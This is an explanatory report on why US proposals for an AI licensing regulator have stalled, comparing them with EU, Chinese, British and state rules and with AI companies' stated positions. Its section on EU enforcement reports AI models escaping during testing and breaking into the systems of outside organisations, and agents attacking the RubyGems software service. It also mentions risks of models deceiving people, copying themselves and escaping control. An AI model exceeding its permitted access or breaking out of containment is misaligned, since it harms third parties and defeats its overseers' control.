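Senators have been proposing a licensing body for AI since 2023, but the proposals have all stalled before a floor vote because a party leader did not schedule one, a committee did not act, or a single senator objected. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be much friendlier to regulation, but President Trump can veto any bill it passes.

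### Three years of stalled proposals

In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law that would have required developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. The two senators led a Judiciary subcommittee, so they could hold hearings, but the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, controlled the Senate's schedule. He was running his own process and held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. In its May 2024 roadmap, his working group called for at least $32 billion a year in AI spending and left regulation to the committees. Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced their licensing requirement as a bill.

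In 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved an AI accountability bill from John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but the full Senate did not vote on it. That December, a bipartisan group led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. Both bills expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

Republicans have controlled both chambers since January 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal returned that September with their testing bill, and a year later they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

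In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft and forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry, civil society and labour groups all objected. Democrats were split between compromising with Republicans and holding out for sweeping rules. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft.

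| Attempt | Where it stopped |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, 2023 | The majority leader chose another process, and no licensing bill followed |
| Thune–Klobuchar accountability bill, 2024 | The Senate floor, where it got no vote |
| Romney group's review office, 2024 | The end of the Congress |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, 2025 | Party leaders, who scheduled no vote |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, 2026 | The House, where it lacked a coalition |
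| AI Kill Switch bill, 2026 | One senator's objection |
| Warner's risk management bill, 2026 | One senator's objection |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, 2026 | The Senate Commerce Committee |

### How one senator can stop a bill

The Senate passes most of its bills by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill immediately, without a recorded vote, and a single objection defeats the request.

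On 29 September 2026 Senator Warner tried this with his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate did pass two of Warner's less contentious bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had earlier blocked the AI Kill Switch bill by objecting. Paul chairs the committee that oversees the Department of Homeland Security, which the bill would have given the power to order shutdowns.

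After an objection, the sponsor can still take a bill through the ordinary route, which requires committee work, days of floor time and usually 60 votes. Cruz's objection therefore shows that Warner could not get a quick vote, but it is not evidence that he lacked the votes to pass the bill the ordinary way. Cruz was also negotiating a rival bill, which gave him a reason to object even if he would have accepted Warner's.

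### Why the September talks stalled

The rival bill had the most powerful sponsors of any AI proposal so far. Thune was now the majority leader, Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks. Under their draft, a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

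The negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests. According to Stan, Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz described the aim more narrowly, as preventing catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. He had already cancelled one markup, the meeting where a committee amends and votes on a bill, because he wanted to deal with child safety first.

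Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not in the talks. She made her concerns public on 9 September (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and she opposed overriding state laws in exchange for anything weaker.

On 14 September President Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and said the government already had tremendous power over the companies. The next day the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said developers "can self-police" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on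 action*. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for acting before the midterm elections as "essentially shut" by 16 September.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill on 29 September, the day of Warner's failed request and the White House accord. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

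Trump's opposition probably made a deal harder, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Cantwell's complaint came five days before his post. The Republican negotiators also had not ruled out letting the government block a model. The Senate's majority leader and the chair of its Commerce Committee spent weeks on a draft that would have allowed it.

### What each side wants from preemption

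Companies want one national rule instead of a different one in each state, and supporters of regulation want a federal law strong enough to justify giving up the state laws. In principle both sides could get what they want, as the chemical industry and its critics roughly did in 2016. But the first serious attempt to override state AI laws offered states nothing in return.

In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. Senate Republicans rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to strike the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with even Cruz in favor and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

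That vote is a poor guide to senators' views on preemption in general. The ban would have suspended state rules without creating federal ones, and its supporters knew before the roll call that they had lost. In the autumn they tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order he threatened some states' broadband grants and asked for a draft federal law. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still needed Congress.

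The June 2026 House draft was the first of these attempts to pair preemption with substantial safety duties. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Her office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal version.

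Safety groups rejected the exchange. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it did too little to justify preemption.

To address the complaint that preemption would start years before federal auditing was ready, a bill could delay preemption until federal standards are in force, or end it if the regulator misses its deadlines. Either provision would give companies a reason to want the regulator to succeed.

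The newest versions of MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER leave stronger state laws in place. That removes the safety groups' main objection, but also what many Republicans and companies wanted from a federal law. Democrats will soon have large majorities, so they have less reason to offer to preempt state laws at the start. They may still need to offer it later, since it is the most valuable thing they could trade for Republican votes or the president's signature.

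### Too many committees

The bills would give pre-deployment regulation to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, the NSA or a new department, each overseen by different congressional committees. A committee has a reason to resist a bill that gives the job to an agency it doesn't oversee, and each additional committee with a claim on a bill is another that can block it.

Several Democrats want a new committee to bring this work together. On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate panel (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, and urged them to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI. He also asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day of the new Congress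 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly.

Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and a stronger role for existing committees (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants to model such a body on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. That committee could send its own bills to both chambers, which joint committees can very rarely do. It was also close to the nuclear programme it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

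A new AI committee could speed up legislation only if it can send bills to the floor. If it can only hold hearings, the existing committees will keep their vetoes, but giving it the power to write laws would require their chairs to give up some of their own. Schumer, who has to manage those chairs, beat Van Hollen in the election for Senate majority leader on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). He will again control the Senate's schedule, as he did when the 2023 framework failed to advance.

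Some obstacles will disappear without any new committee. Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chairmanship, and Cantwell is in line to succeed him. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries is set to replace Johnson as speaker, and in September he cited Trahan's bill as an example of his party's work on AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reports that Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are also starting an AI safety caucus with Republican Nathaniel Moran. A caucus cannot advance a bill, but it can help sponsors find votes.

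### The votes in January 2027

Democrats have won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races still uncalled on 4 December (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them. The table assumes every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
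|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate once debate ends | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. If five Senate Democrats voted no, the bill would need 9 Republican votes to end debate and 16 to override a veto.

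The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein doubts that four Republicans would be easy to find. In Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026), he names Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as "pretty much the only plausible Republican" on most bills. But AI is not a typical issue. Hawley has co-written one of the tougher proposals, and Thune and Cruz have negotiated over another.

Sarah Binder, who studies legislative gridlock, makes a more hopeful point in Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* Few senators sit between the parties, so a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might win a dozen or more. A dozen would also be enough to override a veto if they were willing to defy a president of their own party, but senators who vote for a bill do not always vote to override its veto.

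An override would be harder in the Senate, where supporters would need a quarter of the Republicans, than in the House, where they would need about a sixth. At least five House Republicans (Obernolte, Maloy, Moran, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) have sponsored or helped to release one of the bills or drafts described so far. Even if all five were in the new House and voted to override, supporters would still be 25 votes short there.

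### Why the veto matters more than the filibuster

The filibuster lets 41 senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Democrats could abolish it for legislation with a simple majority, but they disagree about whether to do so (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*).

Abolishing the filibuster would do little to help create an AI regulator while Trump is president. If he vetoes the bill, overriding him takes 67 senators, more than the 60 needed to end debate. If he supports it, he can probably get four Republican senators to vote for it. Abolition would help only if Trump were willing to sign a bill that almost no Republican senator would vote for.

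So what Trump would accept matters most. His posts in September suggest he would veto any strong bill. But the accord he signed two weeks later says that turning its commitments into law may make sense, and his administration has demanded a licence from Anthropic. He may dislike limits on his discretion more than controls on AI companies.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, Londoño (2026) sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity for light-touch regulation that addresses the main concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation. A bill that only required early access and incident reports would be easier for Trump to sign. It would also leave out the power to block deployment, which is the biggest difference between the Commerce bills and current practice.

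### Ways around the deadlock

**The defence bill.** Congress has passed an annual defence authorisation bill for more than six decades, and sponsors often attach unrelated measures to it because few members want to vote against the whole package. A president who vetoes it also puts military programmes at risk. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode only his veto of the defence bill, on 1 January 2021. But inclusion is far from automatic. An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws failed in 2025, and the committee leaders who negotiate the final text tend to drop anything that threatens to delay it.

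Budget reconciliation lets some tax and spending measures pass the Senate with 51 votes. Congress might be able to use it to fund CAISI, but Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would probably rule out a licensing requirement. The president can also veto a reconciliation bill. Ordinary funding bills need 60 votes, but their deadline forces both parties to negotiate.

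Senate Democrats can reject Trump's nominees without help from the House, and committee chairs in both chambers can issue subpoenas. For example, they could subpoena the unpublished framework for reviewing models, or hold up Commerce Department appointments until officials release it. Casey Burgat, a former Congressional Research Service specialist, told Stevenson that investigations would be the majority's most immediate effect. Neither tactic would create a regulator, but both would put pressure on the White House over the current informal system.

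The obvious deal with Trump would trade preemption of state laws for compulsory testing. In his 2025 order, Trump asked for a single national framework, and Democrats could offer one if it gave the government real powers. Hawley has described his bill as a way to "put a little more process" around what the administration already does, which Trump may find easier to accept than a rebuke. Democrats would have to persuade their own side to give up state laws, even though many Democrats do not trust Trump to enforce the federal replacement.

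Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Stevenson that coalitions large enough to override a veto no longer looked inconceivable, especially for bills that return authority from the president to Congress. An AI bill could fit that description if it replaced secret reviews with published standards, deadlines and appeals, but not if it mainly gave the Commerce Secretary new powers.

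### How likely is a law?

Experts disagree about whether Congress will act. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told Newsweek that AI leaders should expect some congressional action on safety. Burgat sees little room for bipartisan legislation of any kind at the moment. None of the scholars quoted here gave a probability for an AI law. A prediction market would be useful only if its question specified which powers the law must include, since a deepfake bill could also count as AI regulation.

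There is no usable forecast, so this rough estimate rests on two assumed probabilities. The first is a 50% chance that the new Congress, which lasts until January 2029, sends Trump a bill that lets a regulator block deployment or requires a licence. Democrats have the votes in the House and strongly want to act, but they still need four Republican senators and agreement among rival sponsors. The second is a 40% chance that Trump then signs the bill or Congress overrides his veto. On these assumptions, the chance of a law is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

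For a weaker law that only required access, testing or incident reports, 70% and 60% seem reasonable, which gives 42%. These numbers are judgements. The estimate for the stronger law depends most on Trump. If he endorsed a bill, the second figure might rise from 40% to 90%, and Republican senators would also find it easier to support the bill.

Even a successful bill might leave enforcement to the next president. If SAFE passed as part of a defence bill in December 2027, its 18-month delay would run until June 2029.

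## What have Europe, China, Britain and US states put in place?

China already makes companies pass a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public, and the European Union will require checks before some AI applications go on sale. Neither system tests whether a frontier model could help cause a catastrophe. Britain tests for that but cannot stop a release. California and New York make developers publish safety plans and report accidents.

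### Two systems inside the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. It regulates AI applications differently from the general-purpose models they are built on, and only the rules for applications include a check before sale.

Those checks apply to "high-risk" systems. Some make or inform sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire, how to mark an exam or whether to grant a loan. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. This is a documented check against the Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark found on European toys and electrical goods.

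For most systems in the sensitive-decision group, the provider does this assessment itself. Outside assessors mainly review some biometric systems and products that already needed an outside check. A company selling hiring software therefore assesses its own product, much as an American car maker does. If the CE mark or the declaration is missing, national authorities can set a deadline for correcting this and then restrict, recall or withdraw the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*.

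General-purpose models need no assessment of this kind and no approval. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for them. The European Parliament pushed for some after ChatGPT appeared, but in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The compromise that December made the duties binding but let developers decide whether to release their models.

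Under the European Commission's working definition, a general-purpose AI model is one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and places heavier duties on its provider. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, so it covers more models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a planned model will cross it. Officials can therefore know about a model while it is still in training.

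The 10²⁵ threshold is only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the computing power suggests, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises on these classifications and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. This flexibility partly solves the problem of outdated thresholds that *Certified Safe* raised, but someone still has to identify the smaller models that should be designated.

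The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks found, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

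### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers to deal with providers first through "technical compliance dialogues", keeping its formal powers in reserve. Those powers have been considerable since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission can demand much deeper access than CAISI or the UK AISI, which test what developers choose to offer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so the provider cannot watch how officials test its model. Any outside experts who do the testing must be independent, and the Commission must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

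If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. A provider that refuses this request, or a request to restrict or withdraw a model, can be fined. Usually the two sides talk first. During these talks the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Providers can also be fined for giving the Office wrong, incomplete or misleading answers.

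In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. This comes close to the blocking power in the American bills, but the Commission can use it only when there is an apparent infringement of the Act as well as an urgent risk of serious damage. Officials would have trouble using it against a model that turned out to be dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule. A company could also challenge the order itself, because the Commission wrote this power into its own procedural rules, while the Act's article on restricting and withdrawing models provides only for requests.

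### Four months of enforcement

The Office began in late August by sending written requests to more than 30 providers, mostly companies with which it had no informal contact, according to Cornelißen. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties, Mätzler reports. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

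The harder cases are the Hugging Face break-in and a similar incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices since.

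In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the Office had not opened a formal case against either company over the break-ins or restricted any of their models.

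A case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research. Both models escaped during testing, so several lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU has the same gap in regulating internal use that Kwon and Casper found in an American bill.

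Companies' reporting has also been patchy. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a May attack by its agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be. The most demanding duties currently depend largely on what companies declare about their computing power and test results. Signatories of an open letter summarised by Uuk, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, few people are available for that work.

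The Commission has published its procedure, unlike the US Commerce Department in the Fable case, and a company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Developers can prepare for this process much more easily than for the Commerce Department's, but a fast-moving danger could cause harm before the process ends unless the Commission is willing to use its emergency power.

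### How Europe postponed its checks before sale

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

The official reason, given in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards were late and that national authorities and assessment systems had not been set up on time. These delays were real. Companies cannot easily show that they meet unfinished standards. Member states also had until August 2025 to name a single contact point for market surveillance, but by March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of one, 高 reports.

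The Omnibus also suited the companies that had asked for a delay. In mid-2025, according to Dawn, European technology firms and some large American ones wanted the Commission to slow down, and it refused. That July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, signed a letter asking for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November.

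The standards were already late when the Commission said no, so their lateness cannot fully explain why it changed its mind a few months later. Worries about Europe's competitiveness had grown in the meantime and were probably the deciding factor. Still, lobbyists would have had a weaker case if the standards had arrived on time.

The Omnibus did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. It also expanded the AI Office's role. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. One practical reason for the different treatment is that one office in Brussels can supervise a few dozen model providers, while the high-risk rules need working authorities in 27 countries and assessors for thousands of products. An American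 approval system that relied on private verifiers would face some of the same risk of starting late.

### China: permission to serve the public

China has had a pre-deployment check since 15 August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The measures require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service can influence public opinion or "mobilise" society, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system.

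"Filing" sounds like mandatory notification, the second rung of the ladder in the first section, but the process works more like a licence:

1. The company tests its own model, or hires someone to do so, and writes a security assessment.
2. It submits the assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its test questions, lists of blocked keywords and information about its training data.
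3. Officials review the documents and can question the model themselves.
4. The case goes to the national CAC. If the CAC accepts it, the service gets a filing number and can open to the public.

Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after it cleared this process. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and the list has kept growing. Smaller applications that call an already filed model go through a simpler registration.

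TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, lists 31 risks that the companies test for, in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or harming the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When it samples 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The 5% limit stops developers from passing with a model that will not discuss China at all.

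These pass marks suit content control, because a company can correct a chatbot that gives a politically awkward answer one time in ten. They would be too low for biological weapons, since a model that gave usable help with a weapon one time in ten would be a disaster. The standard has no tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own, design a pathogen or escape its developer's control. An earlier draft told providers to pay attention to long-term dangers such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but it included no tests for them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control and weapons in more detail, but it is guidance, and filing does not depend on it.

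The filing requirement also has the wrong trigger for catastrophic risk. Companies must file when they serve the public in mainland China, but not when they train a model, use it internally or sell it only to customers abroad. A Chinese laboratory's researchers could therefore use a highly capable model without any filing, even though a weak chatbot offered to the public would require one.

China is evidence that a government can require approval before release for hundreds of AI services without stopping the industry. It is weaker evidence that safety approval would work, because content tests take little effort and the same question bank works for every chatbot. The CAC could add tests for dangerous capabilities to its existing approval process, but its experience is in policing speech. The Chinese government has also hesitated over broader regulation. The State Council's legislative plans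 for 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan did not.

### Britain: tests without a statute

The British government could set up the UK AISI without passing a law because the Institute has no power over anyone. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which can pay scientists to do research with the money Parliament has already granted it. The government would need a statute only to compel companies to cooperate.

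Companies had several reasons to cooperate anyway. At the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The Institute offers free testing by people who can draw on the security services' knowledge, and a good relationship with it makes a developer look responsible. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not provided access before release. By the end of that year, the Institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

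Labour came to power in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's programme, repeated the aim in vaguer language but did not list a bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the legislation, partly to align with the Trump administration. By June they were discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which made agreement harder because the creative industries and AI companies were bitterly divided over the issue.

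The change also showed in February 2025, when Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

In October 2026, ministers tabled an inspection clause instead of the bill they had promised. The clause would give the Institute's work the legal backing it lacks. The White House had interrupted the Institute's access to American models a few weeks earlier, which may be one reason ministers acted. A British statute might not prevent another interruption, since the two governments could give an American developer contradictory orders.

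### California and New York: publish and report

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to the more demanding SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely. Both laws put their main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

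| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Developers publish** | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and similar reports |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **State body** | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
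| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, the company must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it will do about the risk and how it protects the model's weights. Its report on a new model must summarise the risk assessment and describe any role outside evaluators played. The confidential summaries that large developers send the state cover the risks of internal use, something the EU has not clearly secured. The law also protects employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers.

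No official has to read any of this before the model goes on sale. A developer can publish its report on the day of release, and California has no power to rule that the risks are too high. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish, makes false statements or breaks its own framework. A company that promises less in its framework is therefore at less risk of a lawsuit.

New York's new office seems closer to a regulator, since it can collect information from developers, write rules and publish reports on the industry. But it cannot license a model or block its release. The bill that the legislature originally passed would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's amendments removed that prohibition. Even with it, the bill would not have created an approval system, because the developer would have judged the risk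 first and the state could have challenged that judgement only afterwards.

The laws still matter to the federal debate because they have got large companies used to writing safety frameworks and they give Congress text to copy. Congress would also be trading them away in a deal on preemption, and because they are modest, a federal bill would not have to offer much in exchange.

### Which explanation fits?

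| | Must anyone approve the product before release? | Does the review cover catastrophic risk? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, high-risk applications** | Sometimes an outside assessor, from December 2027 | No, it covers health, safety and rights | Yes, for breaking the rules |
| **EU, general-purpose models** | No | Yes | Yes, under conditions |
| **China** | Yes, for public services | Hardly | Yes |
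| **Britain** | No | Yes | No |
| **California and New York** | No | Yes, by the developer | No |

The governments with secure majorities did not go furthest in these cases. A majority reduces the number of veto points, but its leaders still have to want a law. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons and had promised a law, but it did not introduce a bill. The EU has no governing majority of that kind, and the AI Act needed the agreement of both the European Parliament and most national governments. Parliament still passed it by 523 votes to 46. In California and New York, Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office, but the governors weakened the bills.

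Central control better explains China's speed. The CAC published its draft in April 2023, and the final rules applied four months later without a vote in any legislature. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. But central control cannot explain why China's rules cover speech and not weapons, since the same officials could have ordered either. It also made it easy to weaken the rules. The final version was noticeably softer than the draft, which would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true.

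Earlier law best explains what these AI rules contain. Europe has used CE marks on products for decades, and its rules for high-risk AI apply the same method to software. China had required security assessments of influential internet services since 2018 and filings for recommendation algorithms since 2022, so its 2023 rules added chatbots to an existing system. The US federal government also used existing law in June 2026, when it wanted to stop a model quickly and applied export controls designed for other technology.

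However, Britain doesn't fit this theory well. It kept most of the EU's product-safety law after leaving the Union and has its own regulators for drugs and aircraft, but it hasn't extended any of this to frontier models. Product-safety law also doesn't explain the EU's duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added late in response to a new technology. Existing law seems to shape the rules a government makes once it has decided to act, but to have little effect on whether it acts.

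With so few cases, other explanations are possible, including where the developers are based. The EU has the strongest legal powers over catastrophic risk from frontier models, and most of the companies it would use them on are American. Newsom and Hochul had to consider employers and investors in their own states, and California is home to most of the leading American developers.

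## What do AI companies want, and how much influence do they have?

AI companies disagree about regulation, and several have changed position since 2023. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency, later opposed requiring approval before release, and now proposes shared limits on how capable models become. Anthropic used to support disclosure rules and now wants the government to be able to block a release. Most other companies would prefer a single national law with light requirements.

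### OpenAI: from a licence to a shared limit

On 16 May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw those licences. Later that month he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan for governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Decoder quotes their warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar".

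Two years later Altman opposed approval, telling a Senate committee on 8 May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" for American leadership if companies needed the government's permission to release powerful models. That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argued that almost all uses of existing AI should face minimal new regulation, and that companies should not face a "50-state patchwork". If superintelligence arrived quickly, OpenAI expected that ordinary regulation would achieve little and that the company would probably work with the executive branches of several governments.

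In both years OpenAI wanted strict rules only for systems more powerful than the ones it was selling. Models improved enormously in between, so the company's threshold for strict rules rose with its products. Altman may have found the newer models less dangerous than he had feared, but commercial interest would explain the change equally well.

Within days of the signing of the voluntary June 2026 order, OpenAI promised to comply with it, according to Dent (2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

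To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each actual next word a probability pᵢ, its loss over N words is

**L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ**

and its perplexity is e^L. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among seven or eight equally likely words. (Models really predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Lower scores are better. A member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because developers keep getting more from the same computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the comment.

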